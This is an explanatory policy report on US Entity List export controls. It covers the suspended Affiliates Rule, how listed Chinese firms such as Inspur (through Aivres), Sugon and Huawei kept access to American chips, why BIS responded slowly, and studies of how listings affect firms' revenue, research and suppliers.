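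On 9 October, China announced broad new export controls on permanent magnets and rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses. The timing suggests retaliation, although it doesn't show how much of the decision was a response to this particular rule. The two measures became part of the same deal when Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its new controls for the same period, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* by Egan, Fisch and colleagues. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* also links the suspension to the talks.

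China agreed not only to return to the position before October but also to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. This effectively removed some controls dating from 2023.

The Treasury Secretary announced the American side of the deal in a television interview on 30 October. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* notes that the news did not come from BIS, which had written the rule. The firm also found the formal suspension confusing and wondered whether Red Flag 29 was still in force, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) states that all the rule's changes are suspended. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and covers affiliates of listed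 companies from every country, including Russia and Iran as well as China.

The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but just before that date BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported that Beijing would also extend by two months its suspension of measures against American companies on its own trade blacklist.

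### Arguments for and against the rule

The case for the rule is that a listed company benefits under the present standard from creating subsidiaries. It can set up a new one quickly, whereas BIS has to discover the subsidiary, gather evidence, win a committee vote and publish a notice, after which the company can set up another. Under the Affiliates Rule, a new majority-owned subsidiary would face the restrictions from its first day. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, described the rule as "closing the loopholes". BIS also argued that exporters should already be checking ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions.

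Business groups reply that the information is often unavailable. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, told BIS that sellers were halting a wide range of business because they could not establish who owned their customers (USCBC 2025). It said harmless goods and medical products were particularly affected. The council has an interest in fewer restrictions, but BIS also acknowledged that ownership information can be scarce, especially when a listed company is privately held. The government's public screening list would also no longer show every restricted company.

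The council proposed a compromise in which sellers would be liable only if they knew about the listed owner. They could rely on reasonable checks for 365 days, and BIS would publish an indicative list of affiliates. The compromise would reduce costs for honest sellers, some of whom had bought what ArentFox Schiff called "really expensive" ownership software shortly before the suspension. It would also give listed companies more reason to hide their stakes, since a seller that made reasonable checks and found no listed owner could lawfully ship.

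China's response created a diplomatic problem. The rule provoked China much more than another individual listing would have, because it applied to thousands of listed parties and their affiliates at once. It also gave Washington a valuable concession to offer. The rule was in force for only six weeks, partly under the temporary licence, so there is little evidence about how well it would work.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that the rule covers ownership, not control, so a listed company could also cut its stake in a subsidiary from 100% to 49% and try to keep control through contracts or board seats. This is harder than creating a new subsidiary, because someone else has to own the other 51%, and the remaining stake would still be a red flag. But a friendly investor or a founder might be willing to hold the shares.

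A lower threshold would make this harder, but sellers would have to do more ownership checks. BIS asked for comments on the idea when it issued the rule in 2025. When it extended the suspension in November 2026, it had not considered the comments and left them for a future rulemaking.

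## How have listed firms kept their access to American technology?

Listed firms have mostly kept their access through companies that BIS had not listed. Some already belonged to the listed firm's corporate group. Former employees founded others, and traders set up many more. BIS has listed several of them, often years later. It has not listed Aivres, a Californian server maker that has exported billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware since BIS listed its Chinese parent, Inspur Group.

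### Inspur's Chinese subsidiaries

BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 through *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023). According to the South China Morning Post, Inspur was then the world's third-largest supplier of data centre servers, and its publicly traded subsidiary had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021.

The entry named the parent but not the subsidiaries that did much of the business. Under the legally distinct standard, suppliers could keep selling to them for the subsidiaries' own use, but few seem to have been sure of this at the time. The American chip designer AMD said it was seeking clarification. Within a week of the listing, a Commerce Department spokesman said officials were reviewing the entry and would update it "as appropriate".

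BIS took two years to update its Inspur listing. In March 2025, its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. BIS gave them footnote 4, which covers many foreign-made chips, and a policy of denial, stricter than a presumption of denial. Reuters could not immediately establish whether AMD and Nvidia had still been supplying the subsidiaries (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*).

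BIS tried hard to catch variant names. The entry for the publicly traded company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, has eight aliases and 19 addresses, one of them a mirror factory in Hong Kong. Inspur's Chinese name, Langchao, means "wave", so the entry gives one location in Jinan as 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road. This helps a seller whose customer has translated its name differently, but not a seller dealing with a separate company in California.

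### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Inspur's American unit, formerly called Inspur Systems, appeared as Aivres Systems in the publicly traded company's interim report in August 2023, five months after Inspur was put on the Entity List, according to Asia Times. The unit kept the same offices and workforce, according to a New York Times investigation recounted in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*.

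In December 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged BIS to trace who owned the companies that sanctioned firms were using. The following April, Inspur Electronic's annual report no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times said Aivres had become a sister company of Inspur Electronic. The timing is consistent with an attempt to distance the two companies, but it doesn't prove that this was the motive.

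Sources disagree about who owns Aivres. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Inspur Group owned a third of Inspur Electronic, which owned all of Aivres. A later Wall Street Journal investigation also placed the one-third stake in Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached a Chinese start-up*. Asia Times instead took the Journal to mean that Inspur held 33% of Aivres itself. SiliconANGLE's account fits better with Inspur Electronic's August 2023 report, which treated Aivres as wholly owned. Some Chinese commentators have since claimed, without citing any announcement, that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group controls Aivres.

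Aivres is an American company, so the Affiliates Rule would not cover it even if Inspur owned all of it. The exact size of Inspur's stake therefore matters less than the press coverage suggests. Aivres being American may also explain why BIS left it out of the March 2025 listings, even though its sales of advanced Nvidia systems were already public.

### The exports to Southeast Asia

The New York Times published its investigation in September 2026. Its reporters examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, using trade data from the company ImportGenius. They also visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts.

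They found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell systems in volume only around the start of 2025, so most of those machines probably left California after BIS listed the six Inspur subsidiaries.

The buyers included Megaspeed, which BIS listed in November 2026, and Aolani, another cloud operator with data centres in Malaysia. Both served the Chinese internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an earlier Times article, reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company. In a letter, the Republican senator Tom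 Cotton (2025) identified the supplier as an Inspur subsidiary and asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed.

The Wall Street Journal followed two orders. In the smaller, Aivres sold 32 server racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Indosat bought them after signing up INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up, as a customer, and Aivres helped to arrange the deal. The larger order was for Aolani, which planned to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems for ByteDance in Malaysia. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) put that order at roughly 36,000 chips and more than $2.5 billion.

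These two orders allow a rough estimate of how many chips Aivres exported. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, and the Aolani order came to about $70,000 per chip. At those prices, $3 billion would buy between 43,000 and 70,000 Blackwell chips. Even the lower figure is more than four times the roughly 10,000 H200s that several large Chinese internet companies each received through the licensed route in 2026, and Blackwell chips are more powerful than H200s.

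### Did the hardware reach China?

Most of the Blackwell machines in the Times investigation seem to have gone to data centres in Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers. Eastern Mirror's summary says the goods were diverted to China, but more detailed summaries, including the one in Asia Times, describe data centres in the region.

Reports about the Indosat order conflict in a similar way. PC Gamer reported that the servers arrived on "Chinese shores", but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reported that a company in Jakarta operated them. The Jakarta version is more convincing because lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with American rules, and they would hardly have said that about an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to China.

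Whether anyone broke the law depends on the location. No company, wherever it is based, may buy restricted goods on behalf of a listed party. But an American company that buys servers for its own business and sells them to a Malaysian operator is not obviously acting for Inspur, even if Inspur's shareholders profit. A former assistant secretary of commerce told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have let officials scrutinise the customers in such deals.

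A second supply chain does lead into China. The Times reported that the Chinese company Maginfra had imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of these were priced like high-end AI equipment, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), a detailed summary by Taiwan's Liberty Times. Some Chinese universities, including ones involved in defence research, had sought or obtained Maginfra and Inspur servers containing advanced chips.

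Maginfra has no documented direct corporate link to Inspur. But it has state backing and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. These facts make a connection likely but do not show who controls Maginfra. Prices are weaker evidence than serial numbers, because an expensive server may not contain a restricted chip. Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Nvidia said it opposed diversion and worked with well-known partners to ensure that sales complied with US rules.

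Federal officials had begun looking into Aivres by September 2026, but the Times could not establish how far they had got. No public penalty followed in the next three months. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported in late November that Aivres was one of at least two Californian Nvidia customers with Chinese ownership. According to Kommersant's account of the CBS investigation, Aivres has Nvidia's highest partner status. The seven companies that BIS listed in November were all in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

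The November rule on remote access probably affects Aivres more than any listing has. Aivres now generally needs a licence to export restricted chips to Malaysia or Indonesia, and the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States is unlikely to help a firm with a Chinese parent. But the rule came more than three years after the name change. The columnist quoted by Asia Times thought Aivres had used the time well, keeping Inspur's hardware business supplied while the group moved towards Chinese-made chips.

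### Sugon and Nettrix

Aivres already existed when BIS listed its parent, but Nettrix was founded after a listing. BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of high-performance computers, in June 2019 for building supercomputers used by the military. About six months later, a group of former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, which grew into one of China's largest makers of AI servers. SiliconANGLE reported that Nettrix formed ties with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft.

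As a separate company, Nettrix could buy American components. The New York Times described the connection in August 2024 as part of a wider investigation into how Chinese buyers obtained AI chips. *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, in Tom's Hardware, summarised the pattern as setting up a new company and trading through it until Washington caught up. The deals ranged from a few hundred processors to a single transaction worth $103 million.

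BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, in the same notice as the Inspur subsidiaries and almost six years after listing Sugon. Its stated reasons were that Nettrix and three other firms had helped to develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and had provided significant manufacturing capacity to Sugon. It did not rely on who had founded Nettrix. The newsletter Sinocism called Nettrix an "effective cutout" for Sugon, meaning an intermediary that hides the real party.

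That description may be fair, but the public evidence supports two accounts. Nettrix may have bought American parts for Sugon's use, in which case its suppliers could already have needed licences. Or it may have been a real competitor that took over business Sugon could no longer do, and later also manufactured for Sugon, its founders' old employer. In the second case, the listing hurt Sugon but did much less harm to China's supply of servers.

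### Huawei's phone brand and chip suppliers

Huawei, which BIS listed in May 2019, announced in November 2020 that it was selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a state-backed company in Shenzhen. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in running the business. During 2021, Honor was again selling phones with Qualcomm's 5G processors and Google's services. Huawei's own newest models lacked Google's services, and Huawei could get only 4G versions of Qualcomm's chips for them.

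In August 2021, a group of House Republicans asked the Commerce Department to list Honor. The Washington Post reported the following month that the four departments had split evenly, which is not enough for a listing. Those opposed had a reasonable case. Honor regained access only after Huawei had given up a large part of its phone business, and forcing a company to sell a division is a serious effect. But outsiders could not easily check whether Honor's staff, designs and purchasing had separated from Huawei's as completely as its ownership had.

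Huawei had more trouble getting chips, because footnote 1 restricted what foreign factories could make for it. It turned to Chinese plants that were not on the list. One belonged to Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen company run by a former Huawei executive, which was preparing to make chips when BIS listed it in December 2022. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned that Huawei was building a network of plants under other companies' names. In December 2024 BIS listed three more firms with reported links to Huawei: SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao.

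Pengxinwei is the closest example of a successor that failed to regain access. BIS listed the company before its plant was due to begin production, so its American suppliers needed licences when a new factory needs the most equipment and technical help. This closed the legal route early, but the company may have stocked up beforehand or found other suppliers, so the listing did not necessarily stop the plant.

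Huawei also obtained chips made abroad. In October 2024, researchers took apart one of its AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The chip matched a design that TSMC had been producing for Sophgo, a Chinese company that was not listed. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025, in a notice titled *Additions to the Entity List*, but by then TSMC had already made the chips.

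### Russian buyers and Hong Kong addresses

Russian military suppliers have relied on much smaller companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies required licences for exports of almost all advanced electronics to Russia, and BIS listed hundreds of Russian buyers. Trading companies in Hong Kong soon became one of the main routes for Western chips. Many of these companies were new and had only a registered address, often one that a company-formation agent provided to many clients.

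A trading shell costs little to replace and may have closed by the time BIS lists it. Nettrix, by contrast, needed engineers, factories and supplier relationships, so it still existed when BIS listed it. In June 2024 BIS responded to the use of shells by listing eight addresses in Hong Kong, so the restrictions also covered any shells that traders later created there. However, honest businesses also use formation agents at these addresses, and they have to show that they are not part of the trade.

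Listing an address works best when a firm can change its name more easily than its address. Aivres fits this description because it changed its name but stayed in the same offices. However, those offices are in California, where the ordinary test for listing does not apply.

Trading companies also supply AI chips to Chinese buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the value of Aivres's Blackwell exports. The real gap is probably smaller, because smugglers hide their shipments and C4ADS could count only those it found. Even so, the largest documented flow went through an unlisted American company and may have been mostly legal.

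Some listed institutions don't seem to have needed a successor. BIS listed the national supercomputing centre in Jinan in April 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (November 2026) reported that the centre was still obtaining Nvidia's AI products.

### Response times

The table counts calendar months. "Response" means a listing of the company or address that provided the new route.

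| Original restriction | New route | Months until the new route | Response | Months from new route to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Group, March 2023 | Unlisted Chinese and Taiwanese subsidiaries | 0 | Six listed, March 2025 | 24 |
| Inspur Group, March 2023 | Aivres, under its new name by August 2023 | 5 | No listing by early December 2026 | 40 so far |
| Sugon, June 2019 | Nettrix, founded around the end of 2019 | About 6 | Listed, March 2025 | About 63 |
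| Huawei, May 2019 | Honor, sale announced November 2020 | 18 | Departments split in 2021; no listing | None |
| Huawei, May 2019 | Pengxinwei, active by 2022 | Under 43 | Listed, December 2022 | Uncertain |
| Huawei, May 2019 | Sophgo, exposed in October 2024 | Uncertain | Listed, January 2025 | 3 from exposure |
| Controls on Russia, February 2022 | Hong Kong trading companies, during 2022 | Under 11 | Eight addresses listed, June 2024 | 18 or more |

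These are the cases that journalists and officials noticed, so they are not a fair sample. Attempts that BIS blocked quickly would have attracted less attention, and successful ones may still be secret. But the delays are long compared with the working life of an AI chip. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, so a company that keeps its access for 24 months can buy at least one full generation.

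### Why the responses were slow

BIS is small for the job it has. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff, who also handled licence applications, wrote the rules and dealt with every other kind of controlled good. Congress gave it about $191 million in each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and about $235 million for 2026.

BIS's main tool for checking on buyers abroad is the end-use check, in which an official visits a company to see whether it has the goods and is using them as promised. BIS has done somewhat more than a thousand of these a year, across all countries and products. The list has more than 3,400 entities, so BIS could not visit each of them every year, let alone their affiliates. In early 2025, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Checks in mainland China also depend on the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry.

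This staff shortage is a good explanation for why the Hong Kong trading companies escaped notice, because officials had to find thousands of obscure firms. It may also explain part of the delay in listing Nettrix, which BIS did seven months after the Times article. A larger staff might have noticed much sooner that Sugon's former executives were running a major server company.

A shortage of investigators does not explain Inspur's case well. Officials already knew about the subsidiaries, since one of them was among the best-known server makers in the world, and the Commerce Department said publicly in March 2023 that it was reviewing the entry. The End-User Review Committee normally votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal. Sinocism asked why the Biden administration had left a known loophole open for so long, and officials have not publicly answered. One possible reason is that Inspur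 was a major customer for American chips, and listing its subsidiaries would cost the suppliers revenue. Honor's case involved a disagreement between departments, which more investigators could not have settled either.

Diplomacy caused further delay. BIS stopped adding to the list during the trade truce with China, while Aivres was still exporting to Southeast Asia. When the Times published its findings in September, American and Chinese officials were preparing for talks on AI and a visit by President Xi to the White House.

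Members of Congress have also accused the Commerce Department of giving way to Nvidia. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that the department had transferred its Megaspeed inquiry to the Justice Department, and that the inquiry changed after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. In a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on two other committees wrote that the department had reportedly suspended the inquiry after hearing from the company. The allegation is serious, but the letters do not prove it, because the lawmakers relied on press reports and were asking officials to preserve records.

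The Finance Committee letter also cites a report that the department approved Nvidia sales to Chinese companies that had no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, officials missed a warning sign that BIS tells private sellers to look for. Checking an address an applicant supplied takes far less work than tracing a hidden affiliate, so a bigger budget would not by itself have prevented the mistake.

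## How much does a listing hurt the firm that is named?

Chinese firms usually shrink after BIS lists them, but most studies do not find that they cut research spending, and there is little sign that many go bankrupt. Estimates of lost revenue range from no detectable loss to more than half, partly because economists have studied very different firms. American suppliers lose sales too. The harm to both depends on how many licences BIS grants, which has varied a lot.

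### Revenue and size

Most of the evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in listed firms' results after listing with the change in similar unlisted firms' results over the same period. These studies treat the gap between the two changes as the effect of the listing, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The largest estimates come from *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It compared 149 listed Chinese firms with unlisted firms in the same industries between 2012 and 2024, giving more weight to the unlisted firms that most resembled the listed ones. Listing reduced revenue by 58% on average, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year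 to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms that BIS listed before 2020.

Listing had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, the share of a firm's assets funded by its owners rather than by borrowing. This is weak evidence that listed firms survive, because the sample included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing and covered only about one in eight of the Chinese firms on the list.

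Albertson and colleagues suggest that a control on what a firm buys may reduce what it sells because its products get worse without American parts, customers see it as a risk, or it cannot fill its orders. The firm may also move business to companies BIS has not listed. The data could not show this, so some of the 58% may be sales that moved elsewhere in the same corporate group, or to a successor such as Nettrix.

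The firms in the MITRE sample were also fairly small. Before listing, they averaged about 640 employees and 700 million yuan in revenue, roughly a thousandth of Huawei's 2018 revenue. The 58% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a listing would affect a large technology company.

*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found much less damage among bigger firms. Manufacturing and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges had no significant change in total income in the year they were added to the Entity List or the year after. The short follow-up cannot fully explain the difference, since the MITRE firms had already lost 35% of their revenue in the first year. The type of firm probably matters more. The study also counted every company in a listed firm's group as listed, including subsidiaries that could still legally buy American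 goods, which would make the average effect look smaller.

The two studies also differ on productivity. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per worker rose after listing. The MITRE averages imply that it fell by more than a third, because firms lost revenue much faster than they shed staff.

### Research and patents

Studies disagree about how being listed affects a firm's research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that listed firms did more research. Hayakawa and Yang found no change. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found that listed firms filed fewer patents. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) found that innovation fell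 at first, and that Chinese firms then came under pressure to develop their own technology.

| Study | Firms and period | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges, 2013–2022 | Unlisted manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year; little or no change in patents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on mainland exchanges, 2017–2022 | Unlisted companies on the same exchanges | Research input and patent applications up |
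| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT companies on mainland exchanges, 2015–2022 | The most similar unlisted company for each listed one | No significant change in research spending; assets down about 6% |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms with a record of patenting since 2006, listed 2013–2019 | Unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
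| Yu and colleagues | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges, 2010–2017 | Companies the controls did not affect | Innovation down at first, with more home-grown innovation later |

Hayakawa and Yang argue that earlier studies mistook a fall in firms' size for a rise in their research. Research intensity is research spending divided by some measure of the firm's size, often its assets, so it rises when assets fall even if spending stays the same. But a 6% fall in assets would raise the ratio by only about 6%, well below the 16.58% increase that Hu and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues also found that firms spent more on research.

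The choice of comparison firms probably explains the conflicting results better than differences in sample or period, because Zhang and colleagues studied the same exchanges as Hayakawa and Yang over almost the same years and still found an increase in research. Hayakawa and Yang found that BIS was more likely to list productive firms with large government subsidies, and such firms might have increased their research anyway. They tried to correct for this by matching each listed company with a similar unlisted one. Their finding of no change seems more convincing to me than the increases, though a study with few listed firms could miss a moderate effect.

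Subsidies may have helped listed firms keep up their research. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to these firms rose by about 23%. The increase was significant for firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial, while firms under the milder policy of case-by-case review built up inventories instead. Some of the cost of a listing therefore falls on the Chinese government.

The fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed more patents after listing. This suggests that a listing harms research partly by ending collaborations, since an American partner may need a licence to share technology as well as to ship equipment. Listed firms that already had the most patents in their industry suffered less.

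Cao and colleagues could also include companies that don't trade on a stock exchange. Most of the other studies left these companies out, which is a serious gap because Zheng found in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* that only 46 of 670 Chinese entities on the Entity List traded on the mainland exchanges.

### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the main study of American suppliers. It examines what happened to them when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List, which names foreign firms whose use of American goods officials could not verify.

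Suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% in the weeks around the announcement, after allowing for movements in the wider market. That is a loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156. Leaving out the Unverified List barely changed the result. Zheng found a similar fall of 2.93%. These figures reflect what investors expected, not measured losses in sales.

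The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Banks gave them fewer term loans, charged them higher interest and required earlier repayment. But the suppliers did not significantly reduce their capital investment.

Suppliers also ended 50–75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than similar exporters did, and started 60–68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. They may have worried that BIS would list these customers next, or that the customers would pass goods on to listed firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the losses by finding new buyers in the United States or allied countries.

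The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepted in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* that the losses were real, but argued that the position of American companies relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the worst outcome is for a foreign company to fill the order, because the American supplier loses the sale and China gets the technology anyway.

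Another CSIS report, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, examined 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. This fits with the New York Fed's finding on investment. But demand for chips grew enormously over the period, which could have hidden losses at the largest companies.

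### Who replaced them

Listed firms found new suppliers more easily than American suppliers found new customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Investors seem to have expected this shift, since Zheng found that the share prices of listed firms' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48%. But the number of suppliers is a poor measure of quality, and a Chinese replacement may be slower or less reliable than the American original.

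It is less clear whether suppliers in other countries filled the gap. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied listed firms, and took this as a sign that the listed firms were buying more from them. But Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025), in *The impact of US export controls on firms’ export behavior*, used Japanese customs records and found that Japanese firms exported significantly less to Chinese customers after BIS listed those customers. The Japanese firms sold more to unlisted Chinese firms and to countries aligned with the United States.

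Both findings can be true, because a supplier's total revenue can rise while its sales to a listed customer fall. The customs records are better evidence on this point because they track sales to the listed firms. They don't show whether the unlisted Chinese buyers were competing with the listed firms or buying for them.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

BIS tends to list successful firms in strategic industries, which may have been growing faster than others or about to receive more state support. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot see the intelligence that officials use to choose targets.

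Several other restrictions also took effect at about the same time. The United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods in 2018 and 2019, Washington limited American investment in some Chinese companies, and the chip controls began in October 2022. A firm that BIS listed in 2020 might have lost revenue in 2023 because of the chip controls rather than its listing. Comparing it with unlisted firms removes this effect only if the controls hurt those firms equally.

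Firms that expect a listing can stockpile parts beforehand. Stockpiling delays the harm, so the first year after listing looks better than it otherwise would. It also makes the year before listing a poor baseline.

A listing also affects the unlisted firms in the comparison group. Some gain customers from a listed competitor, which makes the listing look more harmful than it is. Others lose American suppliers that have become nervous about selling to China, which makes it look less harmful. Cao and colleagues found a small fall in patents among unlisted Chinese firms working in the same technologies as listed ones, so a listing can harm firms it doesn't name.

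Firms may also disclose less after a listing. Albertson and colleagues could not tell whether a firm that stopped reporting its finances had closed or had stopped seeking foreign credit. The problem is worse for computing power, the resource that matters most to an AI developer, because firms rarely have to report it. China reportedly had two exascale supercomputers running by 2021, but their operators did not enter them in the TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, anonymises Chinese systems in its public dataset of AI supercomputers.

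### Huawei's revenue

Huawei is the best-known case, and its accounts help to separate the effect of the 2019 listing from that of the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips. The table shows the revenue from its annual reports.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | +19% | |
| 2019 | 859 | +19% | BIS listed Huawei in May |
| 2020 | 891 | +4% | BIS restricted foreign-made chips; Huawei agreed to sell Honor |
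| 2021 | 637 | −29% | First full year of the chip rule and without Honor |
| 2022 | 642 | +1% | |
| 2023 | 704 | +10% | |
| 2024 | 862 | +22% | |
| 2025 | 881 | +2% | |

Huawei grew as fast in the year of its listing as in the year before. It had stockpiled parts, and a temporary licence let American companies keep supporting its existing networks and phones until August 2020. It could also still order chips of its own design from TSMC. A rule that BIS announced in May 2020 and tightened that August cut off those orders, and revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

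Trade data also show a drop in 2020. Hayakawa and Ito (2025) compared Huawei's main Japanese suppliers with other Japanese firms in the same industries from 2016 to 2021, and found that the suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020.

The chip rule therefore seems to have hurt Huawei much more than the original listing. But the rule does not account for the whole 29%, because Huawei's revenue no longer included Honor's phones and several Western governments were keeping its equipment out of their 5G networks. The listing might also have done more damage by itself once Huawei's stockpile ran out. The two measures are hard to separate completely because the chip rule applies to Huawei through a footnote to its Entity List entry.

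Profit is a misleading measure of the damage a listing does. Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* recorded a net profit of 113.7 billion yuan, largely because the company had sold businesses, even though its revenue fell sharply that year.

Huawei's revenue recovered strongly but slowly. Fortune (2025) described the company as thriving after its revenue rose by 22% in 2024, helped by phones with advanced processors from SMIC. Growth slowed in 2025, but *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* (Zhang, 2026) called that year's total the second-highest on record. It was still about 1% below the 2020 figure, although the 2020 figure included most of Honor's sales for that year.

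Replacing American technology has also been expensive. Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on research in 2018, about 14% of its revenue. In 2025 it spent 192.3 billion yuan, or 21.8%, according to Huawei (2026). Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since its research budget was already growing quickly before the listing.

### How often BIS grants licences

In October 2021, Congress released figures on how often BIS approved sales to Huawei and SMIC. They cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The numbers below come from a Reuters report carried by MalaysiaNow (2021).

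| Buyer | Licences approved | Value | Share of applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 113 | $61 billion | 69% |
| SMIC | 188 | Nearly $42 billion | More than 90% |

These rates are surprisingly high for two of Washington's best-known targets. SMIC's entry can partly explain its rate, because it applied a presumption of denial only to items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The rates also overstate how much of the original trade could continue, since suppliers have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal. In addition, the figures begin before BIS listed SMIC in December 2020.

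The dollar values of the licences are upper limits on what suppliers could ship. Huawei bought about $11 billion of parts from American firms in 2018, so it probably did not need $61 billion of licensed goods in a few months. A licence normally lasts for several years, and suppliers often ship less than it allows. Some of the licences may also have covered foreign-made goods.

Republicans in Congress thought BIS was far too generous with licences. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy*, chairman Michael McCaul complained that officials denied few, if any, licences for Huawei, even for items on the US control list. We can't tell from the 69% approval rate whether he was right, because BIS can also return applications without approving or denying them.

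The policy later became much stricter. A House Foreign Affairs Committee letter (2023) cited a Reuters report from January 2023 that officials had stopped granting licences for exports to Huawei. Some older licences stayed valid until May 2024, when BIS revoked several, including ones that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.

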